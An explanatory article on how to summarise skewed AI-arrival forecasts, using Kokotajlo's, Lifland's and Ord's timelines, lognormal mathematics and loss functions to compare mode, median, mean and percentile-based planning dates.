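# Mode, median or probability by a date: how to summarise a skewed AI timeline forecast

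## One forecast, several dates

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability, called the milestone. Researchers, AI companies, survey teams and forecasting websites produce these forecasts, and the public mostly sees each one as a single year. The forecaster usually has in mind a probability for every date on which the milestone might arrive, and some probability that it never will. Together these probabilities form an arrival-date distribution. Reducing the distribution to one year requires a rule, such as choosing the most likely year or the year by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. Different rules can give dates that are years or even decades apart for the same forecast.

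Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 illustrates how one forecast can be summarised by several dates. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting advanced AI soon, and his group, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. He forecast the arrival of top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord reproduced the forecast in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* in March 2026 and read these figures off it. The most likely year is 2028, but the chance that TED-AI will have arrived by then is only 27%. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Kokotajlo has since moved his median about a year and a half earlier, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the group reported slightly earlier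 dates again that August.

A journalist could correctly report Kokotajlo's forecast for expert-level AI as 2028, as 2030, or as a roughly one-in-four chance by 2028, which most readers would take to mean that it probably won't happen that soon. All three describe the same curve. The most likely single year is 2028, but the later years combined are more likely.

Ord doubts that the even-odds date does much better in conversation. In March 2026 Kokotajlo's was about four years off, and Ord thinks almost anyone told "4 years" would understand something like three to five. He offers no data for that, but on Kokotajlo's numbers such a listener would be wrong more than three times in four. Ord gives Kokotajlo's chance of arrival by January 2029 as 28%, and the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) dates the 50% point to December 2030.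 That leaves 22% for the two years or so in between, which is nearly the window the listener has in mind.

### Reading the curve

A forecast like this one is normally drawn as a humped curve with dates along the bottom. The height of the curve at any date is the density, which shows how concentrated the probability is around that date. Area under the curve is probability, so the area to the left of a date is the chance that the milestone has arrived by then. This is called the cumulative probability, and it can only stay level or rise as the date moves later.

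Ord also divided Kokotajlo's curve into US presidential terms, which shows density and cumulative probability side by side. The percentages in the second column are his, and the other figures are calculated from them.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Average per year | Chance of arrival by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 9 to 10 points | 28% |
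| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | about 9 points | 63% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | about 3 points | 76% |
| After January 2037 | 24% | at most about 1 point, up to 2050 | |

The mode is the date under the highest point of the curve, here 2028. It has a quirk that the table brings out. The likeliest presidential term is the one that begins in January 2029, although the likeliest year falls in the term before it. Nothing has gone wrong: the later term offers four full years in which TED-AI could arrive, and the current one had fewer than three left. "Most likely" therefore depends on whether one is counting in years or in terms. The cumulative figures do not have this problem, and 63% by January 2033 stays 63% however anyone slices the years before it. (They do need an exact date. The 27% for "by 2028" sits so close to the 28% for January 2029 that it must refer to late 2028,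 not to New Year's Day.)

The median, or 50th percentile, is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. Similarly, the 10th percentile is the date with a 10% chance of earlier arrival, and the 90th is the date with a 90% chance. Kokotajlo's 80% interval runs from his 10th percentile to his 90th, so he gives a 10% chance that TED-AI comes before the interval starts and a 10% chance that it comes after the interval ends, or never.

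The mean is the average date, with each date weighted by its probability. AI forecasters rarely quote it, perhaps because it is so sensitive to the latest dates in a forecast. If the last tenth of Kokotajlo's probability, the part beyond his 90th percentile, were moved a century later, the mode would stay at 2028 and the median at 2030, but the mean would move ten years later. If any of that probability belongs to "never", the mean has no finite value.

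A distribution is right-skewed when its tail of late dates is longer than its tail of early ones. Kokotajlo's 10th percentile is about three or four years before his median, and his 90th is at least nineteen years after it. His colleague Eli Lifland's forecast in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is even more skewed, though it is for a different milestone, the Automated Coder, which an AI company has reached when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland's 10th percentile was mid-2027, five years before his median of mid-2032, and his 90th was 2085, more than fifty years after the median. In a forecast of this shape, the mode usually comes first, the median some way after it, and the mean, if there is one, later still.

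### Why the late side is longer

The simplest reason for the skew is that an event that hasn't happened yet can't happen in the past. In March 2026 the earliest possible date for TED-AI was that same month, less than five years before Kokotajlo's median, but there was no limit on how late it could arrive. If a forecaster expects something within a few years but wouldn't be astonished to be wrong by twenty, an error that large can only mean it happens later than expected.

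Uncertainty about the speed of progress also skews a forecast towards later dates, even when the milestone is years away. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that some measure of AI ability has to double twelve times before the milestone, and that the best guess for each doubling is four months, which puts the milestone four years away. If progress is twice as fast, the milestone arrives in two years. If progress is half as fast, it takes eight. Misjudging the speed by a factor of two can therefore make the milestone two years early or four years late. Real forecasts have several uncertain rates, for chips, money, researchers and algorithms, and because these multiply one another, the proportional errors can compound.

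Some modellers build this kind of uncertainty into their inputs. One input to Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an older model of AI timelines, is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal statistical judge to tell machine writing from human writing. Epoch put the median at 53.1, the 15th percentile at 9.84 and the 85th at 290. Both percentiles differ from the median by a factor of about 5.4, but the 85th is 237 above it and the 15th only 43 below.

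A multiplier like that does not automatically skew the dates, though. If the uncertain multiplier applies to the computing power that the milestone requires, and the available computing power grows by the same percentage each year, a requirement five times larger delays the milestone by exactly as many years as a requirement five times smaller brings it forward. The skew in the multiplier then does not carry over to the dates. The dates become skewed again when the growth rate is itself uncertain, or when growth may slow down. The AI Futures Project sees a significant chance of a slowdown in the near future, as developers run into limits on chip production, investment and energy.

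Kokotajlo's notes from December 2025 show how much the assumed growth rate matters. His model extrapolates the length of coding task that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. He preferred to assume that this length grows faster than exponentially, which put the arrival of the Automated Coder in 2029. Changing only that assumption, to plain exponential growth, moved the date to 2034. Plain exponential growth at the faster pace of recent models, with a doubling about every four months, gave 2030. He had no decisive way to choose between these assumptions, so a distribution that reflects his uncertainty has to cover all three.

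Allowing for problems the model leaves out shifts the tail of a forecast much more than the median. Lifland moved his dates later to account for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. This moved his median for the Automated Coder by about a year and a half, from late 2030 to mid-2032, and his 90th percentile by 23 years, from 2062 to 2085.

The far end of the tail holds the probability that the milestone is never reached, or not within the period the forecast covers. A graph that stops in 2050 cannot show this probability as part of the curve, because it lies to the right of every date. The forecast has a median date only if this probability is below one half, and a 90th percentile date only if it is below one tenth. Some forecasters therefore give a conditional median, which assumes that the milestone does arrive (before 2100, for example). This will be earlier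 than the unconditional median whenever there is any real chance that the milestone doesn't arrive.

### The same milestone, or no comparison

Two forecasts may give different dates because they predict different things, even when both report a median. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project gave Lifland's median for TED-AI as January 2035, about two and a half years after the median he had given for the Automated Coder a month earlier. The TED-AI date is later because matching human experts at nearly everything is harder than replacing programmers, not because he had become more sceptical in between.

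Such gaps are easy to mistake for changes of mind. In a July 2026 interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median for the full automation of AI research and development. That is two years earlier than the December 2030 he gave for TED-AI in January. Part of the difference is a real change in his forecast, and the rest comes from the milestone, because AI could take over AI research before it matched top experts in every other field. TED-AI covers nearly every field. A reader of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, who doubted that AI would match expert mechanical engineers any time soon, asked whether TED-AI included visual and spatial work and was told that it did.

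With larger groups, the wording of the question can matter more than any disagreement about AI. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, which the AI Futures Project cites, produced a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and a median of 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of all human occupations.

Public arguments often compare forecasts that differ in both the milestone and the summary statistic. Ord contrasts Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI. In January 2025 Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. They plainly disagree, but the eighteen years between 2027 and 2045 don't measure by how much, because Amodei gave a most likely date and Erdil gave a median, for different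 milestones. Ord's own median of 2038 can't be compared directly with Kokotajlo's 2030 either, because Ord's milestone is AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its aims were bad and is already doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress.

Two forecasts can use the same definition and still not be comparable. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead announced in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates would from then on assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. They admitted that they had not been clear about this before. The probability of TED-AI by 2030 *if nobody slows down* should normally be higher than the unconditional probability of TED-AI by 2030.

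Even when the milestone and conditions are settled and a forecaster gives an honest distribution, a student considering a five-year doctorate or a ministry drafting a law still has to decide what to look for in it. Ord thinks that planning around any single date is a mistake. A more specific proposal is to drop central dates and plan on the probability of arrival before 2030. For Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, that probability is roughly 40%, if one interpolates between his figures for January 2029 and December 2030. The same forecast can also be summarised as "2028" or "2030", so a person who has to make a decision needs to know which summary to ask for.

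## The mathematics: why the summaries separate

We can calculate exactly how far apart the mode, median and mean are in an invented forecast that follows a simple formula. Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a forecaster gives an AI milestone a 50% chance of arriving within five years. She thinks of her possible errors as factors, so she gives the same chance, 24%, to a wait less than half that long (under two and a half years) and to a wait more than twice that long (over ten years).

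The lognormal distribution has this symmetry. If a wait is lognormal, its logarithm follows the ordinary bell curve, and two numbers fix the whole forecast. One is the median wait, *m*, here 5 years. The other is the spread, σ (sigma), here 1. A σ of 1 means that the forecaster gives about a 68% chance that the wait is within a factor of 2.72 of five years, which is to say between 1.8 and 13.6 years. The chance of arrival within *t* years is

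Φ( ln(*t*/*m*) / σ )

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of *z*. The three central dates follow from *m* and σ.

| Summary | Formula | Wait | Date | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | *m* × exp(−σ²) | 1.84 years | early November 2028 | 16% |
| Median | *m* | 5 years | 1 January 2032 | 50% |
| Mean | *m* × exp(σ²/2) | 8.24 years | late March 2035 | 69% |

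The mode comes early because the same proportional range covers less time when the wait is short. A margin of 10% either side spans about five months for a two-year wait and two years for a ten-year wait. Probability that is symmetrical in proportional terms is therefore concentrated at short waits when plotted against calendar time. This gives the density a factor of 1/*t*. The logarithm of the density is −ln *t* − (ln *t* − ln *m*)²/(2σ²), plus a constant. The mode is where its slope with respect to ln *t* is zero, at ln *t* = ln *m* − σ².

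The mean comes late because the late errors, which are larger in years, pull the average up.

The mode is also less definite than a single date suggests. In this forecast, the chance of arrival is 12.6% during 2028 and 12.5% during 2029. A tiny change of opinion would move the most likely year from 2028 to 2029, with almost no effect on the rest of the forecast.

The probability of arrival "by 2030" depends a good deal on the exact day meant. It is 30% before 1 January 2030 and 41% before 1 January 2031, and someone who says "by 2030" might mean either. When the AI Futures Project reconstructed its members' past forecasts, it read a year given without a date as the middle of that year, which gives 36% here.

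### Is the lognormal realistic?

A lognormal curve fits the early years of Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI surprisingly well. If the curve starts in January 2026 and matches his peak in mid-2028 and his median in December 2030, it has a σ of about 0.83. It then puts 27% of its probability before the end of 2028, the same figure Ord read off Kokotajlo's own curve. The fit is worse further out, with the lognormal putting 17% after January 2037 where Kokotajlo has 24%.

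Crowd forecasts have had much the same shape. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in April 2025, described curves on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold that peaked around the end of 2027 and had medians in 2031. A lognormal with that peak and median would have a σ of about 0.9.

Lifland's forecast for the Automated Coder has a longer right tail than a lognormal with the same 10th percentile and median. If time is measured from the end of 2025, when the AI Futures Project published the forecast, his 10th percentile and median imply a σ of about 1.1, while his median and 90th percentile imply about 1.7. A σ of 1 is therefore reasonable for an example, but it probably understates the tail.

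### The same median with a different spread

Changing only σ leaves the median where it was and moves nearly everything else.

| σ | Mode | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | Before 1 Jan 2030 | Before 1 Jan 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | November 2030 | 1 January 2032 | August 2032 | June 2036 | 15% | 33% |
| 1 | November 2028 | 1 January 2032 | March 2035 | January 2045 | 30% | 41% |
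| 1.5 | July 2027 | 1 January 2032 | May 2042 | March 2061 | 37% | 44% |

Three forecasters could all give the start of 2032 as their median, yet put the chance of arrival before 2030 at 15%, 30% and 37%. The early probability therefore can't be recovered from the median alone. The spread can also matter more than a moderate disagreement about the median. With σ kept at 1, moving the median a year later, to the start of 2033, only lowers the chance of arrival before 2030 from 30% to 24%.

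A forecaster who becomes less sure of her median, without moving it, has to raise her probability of AI arriving by every date before the median and lower it for every date after. With a fixed median, greater uncertainty is therefore a reason to worry more about the near future, although the probability for any date before the median can't rise above 50%.

A forecast with a later median can still give a higher probability of early arrival. A lognormal forecast with a median at the start of 2037 and a σ of 1.5 gives a 21% chance of arrival before 2030, while the forecast in the table with a median at the start of 2032 and a σ of 0.5 gives 15%. The forecast with the later median also has the earlier mode (January 2028, against November 2030).

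*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) provides a real case of equal medians with unequal spreads. Lifland and Jurkovic each put their own estimates into the same model to forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. Both got a median of 2027 and a 10th percentile of 2025. Lifland's 90th percentile was 2039 and Jurkovic's was 2033, a disagreement that the medians alone would have hidden.

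The gap between the mode and the median also depends on the spread. For any lognormal forecast, the chance of arrival by the mode is Φ(−σ), which is 31% when σ is 0.5, 16% when it is 1 and 7% when it is 1.5. The milestone is therefore less likely to have arrived by its most likely date when the forecast is wider.

### If the milestone may never arrive

Suppose the forecaster with a σ of 1 gives a 20% chance that the milestone never arrives, and keeps the same lognormal curve for the remaining 80%. Every cumulative probability shrinks by a fifth, so the chance of arrival before 2030 falls from 30% to 24%. The median moves to November 2033, when the original curve reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The forecast no longer has a 90th percentile or a finite mean.

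The peak of the curve stays in November 2028, only a fifth lower. The mode is robust only if "never" is excluded from the possible answers. The chance of arrival in 2028, the most likely year, is now 10%, while the chance of no arrival is 20%. If "never" counts as one possible answer alongside each calendar year, it is the most likely answer, twice as likely as 2028.

As the chance of no arrival approaches one half, the median becomes extremely sensitive to it.

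| Chance of no arrival | Median | Chance before 1 January 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | January 2032 | 30% |
| 20% | November 2033 | 24% |
| 40% | early 2040 | 18% |
| 49% | 2066 | 16% |
| 50% or more | none | 15% or less |

Between the rows for 40% and 49%, the median moves by a quarter of a century, but the chance before 2030 moves by less than three percentage points. The forecaster has changed her mind by only nine points, on a question that may not affect any decision she has to make this decade. Two people who agree closely about the next few years can therefore have very different medians because they disagree about whether the milestone is possible in principle.

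Forecasters sometimes exclude part of this probability by assumption. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe, no slowdown imposed by governments or AI companies, and no serious disruption to supply chains. A reader who sees a 20% chance of such an interruption, and thinks it would delay the milestone indefinitely, would need to make the same adjustment as in the second row of the table.

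### Years or doublings

The mode depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. Kokotajlo's presidential terms show this effect, and so does the lognormal. If the forecaster counts in years, 2028 is the most likely. She could instead use periods that double in length. The original forecast, with no chance of "never", gives a 13% chance that the wait is between one and two years, 23% for two to four years, 27% for four to eight, and 20% for eight to sixteen. The most likely period is then four to eight years, from the start of 2031 to the end of 2034. If she plots the curve against the logarithm of the wait, it becomes a symmetrical bell that peaks at exactly five years, the start of 2032.

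Both graphs are correct and show the same probabilities. The peak moves by more than three years because the density at a point depends on how much the scale stretches or compresses the time around it. The median stays at the start of 2032 because half the probability lies before that date on any scale that keeps the dates in order. Every other percentile and every cumulative probability also stays the same.

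This matters when forecasters work in quantities that grow exponentially, such as computing power. If the growth rate were constant and known for certain, the number of doublings would be proportional to the number of years, so the most likely point on a logarithmic scale of computing power would match the most likely year. When the growth rate is uncertain, the two can differ, even if everyone agrees on the average rate.

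### Adding up most likely durations

Many forecasts split the time to a milestone into stages. When the stage durations are right-skewed, adding up the most likely length of each stage gives a date that is much too early.

Suppose four stages follow one another and are independent, so a delay in one doesn't change how long the next is likely to take. The length of each stage is lognormal, with a median of 1 year, a σ of 0.8 and therefore a mode of 0.53 years. No simple formula gives the exact distribution of the total, but a lognormal with the same mean and variance, which has a σ of about 0.45, is a good approximation.

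| | One stage | Four times one stage | The actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 0.53 years | 2.1 years | about 4 years |
| Median | 1 year | 4 years | about 5 years |
| Mean | 1.38 years | 5.5 years | 5.5 years |

Counting from the start of 2027, the sum of the modes is 2.1 years, which falls in February 2029. The most likely date for the end of the fourth stage is around the start of 2031, and the median is around the start of 2032. The chance that all four stages finish within 2.1 years is only two or three per cent. Each stage has a 21% chance of being as quick as its mode, and to finish within the sum of the modes, all four would have to be that quick, or an even quicker stage would have to make up for a slow one.

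Only the means can safely be added, and they can be added whether or not the stages are independent.

Some readers of *AI 2027* argued about this online in October 2025, while checking the scenario against events. One of its authors had said that the scenario was close to most of the authors' modes when they published it. A reader objected that "mode" was ambiguous, having taken it to mean that the authors wrote the story by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next. The reader pointed out that for a series of right-skewed durations, this procedure reaches the end too soon, and the mode of the whole series will be closer to its median. This happens with the four stages, whose individual modes add up to 2.1 years, while their total has a mode of about 4 years and a median of about 5.

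The author replied that, for timelines, "mode" meant only the most likely year for the superhuman coder to arrive. The author thought the mode wasn't well defined for most of the story's other choices, because it depended on how one divided up the possibilities. No particular algorithmic breakthrough is likely in any given month, so a writer who always chose the most likely next month might write a story with no breakthroughs, even though at least one was probable. The authors had therefore considered both how likely each step was and whether the story as a whole was plausible.

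Another participant gave the analogy of a picture in which every pixel independently has a 51% chance of being black and a 49% chance of being white. The most likely single picture is completely black, but almost every picture the process produces is about half white.

The reader's objection depends on the stages being at least partly independent. If they were perfectly correlated, so that all four took equally long, the total would be four times the length of a single stage. Its mode would then equal the sum of the stages' modes, 2.1 years, and its median the sum of their medians, 4 years. Real stages are presumably partly correlated, since the same shortage of chips or talent could delay several of them. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for this by drawing their stage lengths with a positive correlation.

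Their stages show how large the error could be with realistic spreads. One of their two models starts from an AI that has mastered a benchmark of research engineering tasks, then estimates several further gaps before the superhuman coder, including coping with very large codebases, working without ready-made tests and feedback, and becoming fast and cheap enough. Lifland modelled six gaps as lognormal and gave a median and 80% interval for each, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. For coping with large codebases, his median was 3 months and his interval ran from half a month to 18 months.

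The six medians add up to 24.5 months. The six means, calculated from those intervals, add up to about 68 months, and the six modes add up to about 4 months because each is less than a month. A forecaster who used Lifland's estimates but added the most likely length of each gap would have predicted that an AI would cross all six gaps in about 4 months. Lifland and Jurkovic avoided this by repeatedly sampling a length for every gap and summing the samples, which gives a distribution for the total.

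### Running a model at its medians

Modellers often run a model once with every uncertain input at its median, because a single run is easy to explain and plot. The AI Futures Project reports the result separately as the "arrival date with median parameters". It warns that this date can differ significantly from the median date across its Monte Carlo simulations, which run the model many times with randomly drawn inputs.

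A single run with each of the four independent stages set to its median gives a total of 4 years, but the median of the total is about 5 years.

Whether there is a gap depends on how the model combines its inputs. If only one input is uncertain, and a higher value always means a later date, the median input gives the median date exactly. Multiplying independent lognormal inputs also leaves no gap, because the median of the product is the product of the medians. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* has a calculation of roughly this kind. It starts from a coding uplift of 2, meaning AI doubles the speed of coding, and assumes that the uplift minus one doubles every five months. The Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, so the uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the doubling time were the only uncertain input, 21 months would also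 be the median wait.

The gap is larger when requirements must be met in parallel rather than in sequence. Suppose the milestone needs both a new algorithm and a new generation of chips, and that the waits for them are independent, each again with a median of 5 years and σ of 1. Running the model with both waits at their medians gives the start of 2032. But the chance that both have arrived by then is a half times a half, or 25%, and the true median is August 2035, so the run is nearly four years too early. If *either* would be enough, the true median is November 2029, and the same run is about two years too late.

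Inputs that are choices between different assumptions cause trouble of another sort. In the simpler of their two models, Lifland and Jurkovic extrapolated the length of coding task that AI can complete. Lifland gave a 45% chance that this length would grow exponentially, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. His medians for the other main inputs were a starting length of 15 minutes, a required length of ten years of work, and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. With 2,000 working hours to the year, that is about 16 doublings. They take about 6 years if growth is exponential, 3 years if the doublings speed up, and 14 if they slow down. (This leaves out the model's smaller adjustments and any help that AI gives to its own development.)

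Plain exponential growth is the middle assumption when ranked by speed, so a single run with median inputs gives 6 years. That run leaves out the faster assumption, although Lifland thought it just as likely. Once the other inputs vary too, the median of the simulations should fall between 3 and 6 years, earlier than the single run. With stages in a row, by contrast, the single run came out too early. A reader who has only the date from median parameters therefore can't tell whether it is too early or too late without knowing how the model works.

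### Three years in which nothing happens

A forecaster's median can move later even if she has not changed her mind. Suppose the milestone has not arrived by 1 January 2030 and the forecaster with the original curve has learned nothing else. She rules out the dates before 2030, which held 30% of her probability, and scales the remaining 70% up to 100%. Half of the remaining probability lies before late May 2034, so her new median is two years and five months later than the old one.

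| If nothing has arrived by the start of | Median date | Median wait from then | Chance of arrival in the coming year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | January 2032 | 5.0 years | 5% |
| 2028 | May 2032 | 4.3 years | 13% |
| 2030 | May 2034 | 4.4 years | 15% |
| 2032 | October 2036 | 4.8 years | 14% |
| 2035 | July 2040 | 5.5 years | 13% |

The median wait shrinks at first and then starts to grow. By 2035 the forecaster's median wait is longer than it was in 2027, even though she is still using the original curve. Someone who saw only her published medians would think she kept postponing the date. Giving some probability to "never" makes the effect stronger. With a 20% chance of no arrival, the median moves almost four years, from November 2033 to September 2037, over the same three quiet years.

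The mode behaves even more oddly. The original curve falls steadily after November 2028, so from then on, as long as the milestone has not happened, the highest point of the remaining curve is always the present. On every 1 January from 2029, the most likely year is the one that has just begun. A forecaster who reported only the mode would predict the milestone for "this year" every year, despite applying the rules of probability correctly.

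The probability of arrival before a fixed date also changes as the time left runs out. The chance of arrival before 2030 starts at 30%, then drops to 27% if nothing has arrived by the start of 2028 and to 15% if nothing has arrived by the start of 2029, even without bad news about AI. A figure for "before 2030" therefore needs to include the date the forecaster gave it, and a plan based on it needs a new figure every year.

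The forecast also does not necessarily narrow as time passes. In the example, the 80% interval widens from 16.6 years at the start of 2027 to 18.3 years at the start of 2030. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should reduce the uncertainty about the Automated Coder, one of its forecasters answered that it should on average, but that the uncertainty could easily increase. If timelines came to look longer, the uncertainty would spread over more years of the right tail, where computing power and the research workforce also grow more slowly.

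Real forecasters also learn other things over three years. The fair way to judge whether one has changed her mind is to compare her new median with the one her old curve implies for the new date. If the forecaster in the example gives a median of early 2033 when 2030 begins, she has become *more* optimistic since 2027 about the speed of progress, even though her published date is a year later than before.

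## Decision theory: which summary suits which decision

The best date to plan for depends on the consequences of being wrong. Statisticians describe these with a loss function, which assigns a number to how bad each possible error would be. Someone with a loss function and a distribution of arrival dates can calculate the average loss from planning for each date and choose the date with the lowest. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Tilmann Gneiting (2009) objected to the common habit of asking for "a forecast" and picking an error measure later, because the best answer changes with the measure. In the lognormal example, with a median wait of five years from the start of 2027 and a σ of 1, three ordinary loss functions give best dates from 2028 to 2035.

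### Hits, distances and squares

The mode suits someone who gains only by being exactly right. In an office sweepstake on the year of arrival, a guess one year out loses just like a guess thirty years out, so the best entry is the most likely year, 2028. Few real preparations work like that. A shelter finished a year after a storm may be as useless as one finished thirty years after, but a shelter finished a year before the storm still protects people.

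In a sweepstake, the best guess depends on how close a guess must be to the actual date to win. Gneiting's general answer is the midpoint of whichever interval of the permitted width is most likely to contain the date.

| What counts as a hit | Best guess | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Within six months | late November 2028 | 13% |
| Within a year | early February 2029 | 25% |
| Within five years | late April 2032 | 76% |
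| Actual wait between half and twice the forecast wait | 1 January 2032 | 51% |

The last row follows a standard that Henderson, Jones and Stare proposed for survival times, which Gneiting discusses. They thought most people would call a forecast of two months to live reasonably accurate if the patient died after one to four months. Under that standard, the best guess for the lognormal is the median, so someone who just wants to be about right can end up at either end of a three-year range, depending on what they count as close.

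The median is the best summary when the loss grows in proportion to the error, at the same rate in both directions. Moving the chosen date one day later reduces the loss by one day's worth if the milestone arrives after that date, and increases it by the same amount if the milestone has already arrived. Moving the date later therefore reduces the expected loss as long as the milestone is more likely to arrive after the date than before it, which is true until the date reaches the median.

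If the loss grows with the square of the error, a four-year mistake is sixteen times as bad as a one-year mistake, so the small chance of a very late arrival strongly affects which date is best. The average squared error equals the variance of the forecast, which doesn't depend on the chosen date, plus the squared distance between the chosen date and the mean. The best choice is therefore the mean, late March 2035.

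The mean is also useful for budgeting. If a foundation pays £1 million a year for a monitoring team until the milestone arrives, its expected total cost is £8.24 million, although it has an even chance of paying less than £5 million. If there is any chance that the milestone never arrives, the expected cost is infinite unless the foundation discounts later years or sets an end date.

### When being late costs more

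None of these loss functions fits a safeguard, because AI that arrives before its safeguard usually does more harm than a safeguard that sits idle. Suppose each year the safeguard is late adds a loss of 4, and each year it is early adds a loss of 1, from upkeep and work that goes out of date. The planner chooses a readiness date *r*, and *F*(*r*) is the probability that the milestone has arrived by then.

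Moving *r* a day later adds 4 days' worth of cost if the milestone has already arrived and saves 1 if it hasn't. The two balance where

4 × *F*(*r*) = 1 × (1 − *F*(*r*)), so *F*(*r*) = 1/5.

The planner should aim for the 20th percentile, which is late February 2029 in the example. More generally, if each year of being late causes a loss of *a* and each year of being early causes a loss of *b*, the target is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches *b*/(*a* + *b*).

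| Date the planner aims for | Average years too late | Average years too early | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode, early November 2028 | 0.10 | 6.51 | 6.93 |
| 20th percentile, late February 2029 | 0.16 | 6.25 | 6.89 |
| Median, 1 January 2032 | 1.19 | 4.44 | 9.20 |
| Mean, late March 2035 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 15.78 |

Aiming for the median gives an expected loss a third higher than aiming for the 20th percentile, and aiming for the mean gives more than twice the loss of the 20th percentile. The mode does nearly as well as the 20th percentile here, but only by luck, because its percentile changes with σ. A planner who always aimed for the mode would in effect change their assumptions about the losses whenever the forecaster became more or less sure.

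The best plan under these penalties still leaves the safeguard idle for more than six years on average. The planner will probably turn out to have been ready years too early, as a sensible planner should expect when being late is worse than being early.

Percentiles also work well when the forecast includes a chance of no arrival. If the forecaster gives "never" a 20% chance, the 20th percentile moves less than five months, from late February to mid-July 2029, while the median moves 22 months. The loss per year of error can also vary over time. Gneiting shows that the same percentile stays best under any rescaling of time that keeps dates in order, for instance if a year in the 2040s counts half as much as a year in the 2020s. The 4-to-1 ratio still has to hold throughout.

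### Whether to act at all

Often the decision is whether to spend money on preparation now, rather than which date to be ready by. Weather forecasters have a standard model for this, the cost-loss model, which Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020) explain in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* using an outdoor event. Cancelling costs *C* whatever the weather. Going ahead costs nothing if the weather is good and *L* if it is bad. If the probability of bad weather is *p*, going ahead costs *pL* on average, so the organiser should cancel when *pL* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the case where precautions cost a tenth of the loss. The user should then act whenever the probability exceeds 10%, even though at that threshold the bad weather won't come nine times out of ten.

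For AI, the rule is to prepare now if

probability of arrival before the relevant date × loss avoided > cost of preparing.

If a ministry can spend £2 million to avoid £10 million of damage, it should act when the probability of arrival is above 20%. If the preparation would prevent only half the damage, the loss avoided is £5 million and the threshold rises to 40%. Depending on its cost and effectiveness, preparation can therefore be worthwhile for an unlikely arrival, or not worthwhile even for a likely one.

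The threshold rule and the 20th-percentile target come from the same comparison. Let *p* be the probability that the AI has arrived by a given day. If it hasn't, having the safeguard in place means a loss of 1; if it has, lacking the safeguard means a loss of 4. Having the safeguard gives the lower expected loss once 4*p* exceeds 1 − *p*, or equivalently once *p* exceeds 20%, which happens at the 20th percentile of the forecast. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, proved more generally that every sound penalty for a percentile forecast is a weighted sum of penalties for yes-or-no decisions, one at each possible date. A planner gets the same answer by asking whether the probability of arrival before 2030 is above 20% or whether the 20th percentile falls before 2030.

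Some planners prefer to minimise the regret they could feel afterwards. Preparing unnecessarily would cost the ministry £2 million, while failing to prepare when it needed to would leave it £8 million worse off than it could have been. If it only tries to avoid the larger regret, it will prepare whether the probability is 1% or 50%, because the probability isn't part of the comparison. The interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists choosing a plan that minimises regret rather than maximises impact as a planning mistake.

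### Which date belongs in the rule

The relevant date depends on two facts about the preparation rather than about AI. These are its lead time, which is how long it takes to become useful, and when the planner can next revisit the decision.

Suppose a safeguard has a two-year lead time and a ministry reviews its plans every January. If work starts on 1 January 2027, the safeguard will be ready at the start of 2029. Waiting for the next review would delay that to the start of 2030. If the AI arrives after that, starting in 2028 would be soon enough. The relevant date is therefore 1 January 2030, which is the next review plus the lead time.

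The 30% probability that the milestone arrives before 2030 still overstates the case for starting now. It includes an 18% chance that the milestone arrives before 2029, in which case even an immediate start would be too late. Starting this year rather than next makes a difference only if the milestone arrives during 2029, which has a probability of 12.5%. If a half-finished safeguard gives some protection, the useful figure lies between 12.5% and 30%.

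The lead times and review dates in this table are invented, and the probabilities come from the lognormal example.

| Preparation | Lead time | Next chance to decide | Relevant date | Arrival by then | Arrival when only a start now is in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan | 6 months | 6 months | start of 2028 | 5% | 4% |
| Technical safeguard | 2 years | 1 year | start of 2030 | 30% | 12.5% |
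| New law | 3 years | 4 years | start of 2034 | 63% | 33% |
| Research institute | 5 years | 5 years | start of 2037 | 76% | 26% |

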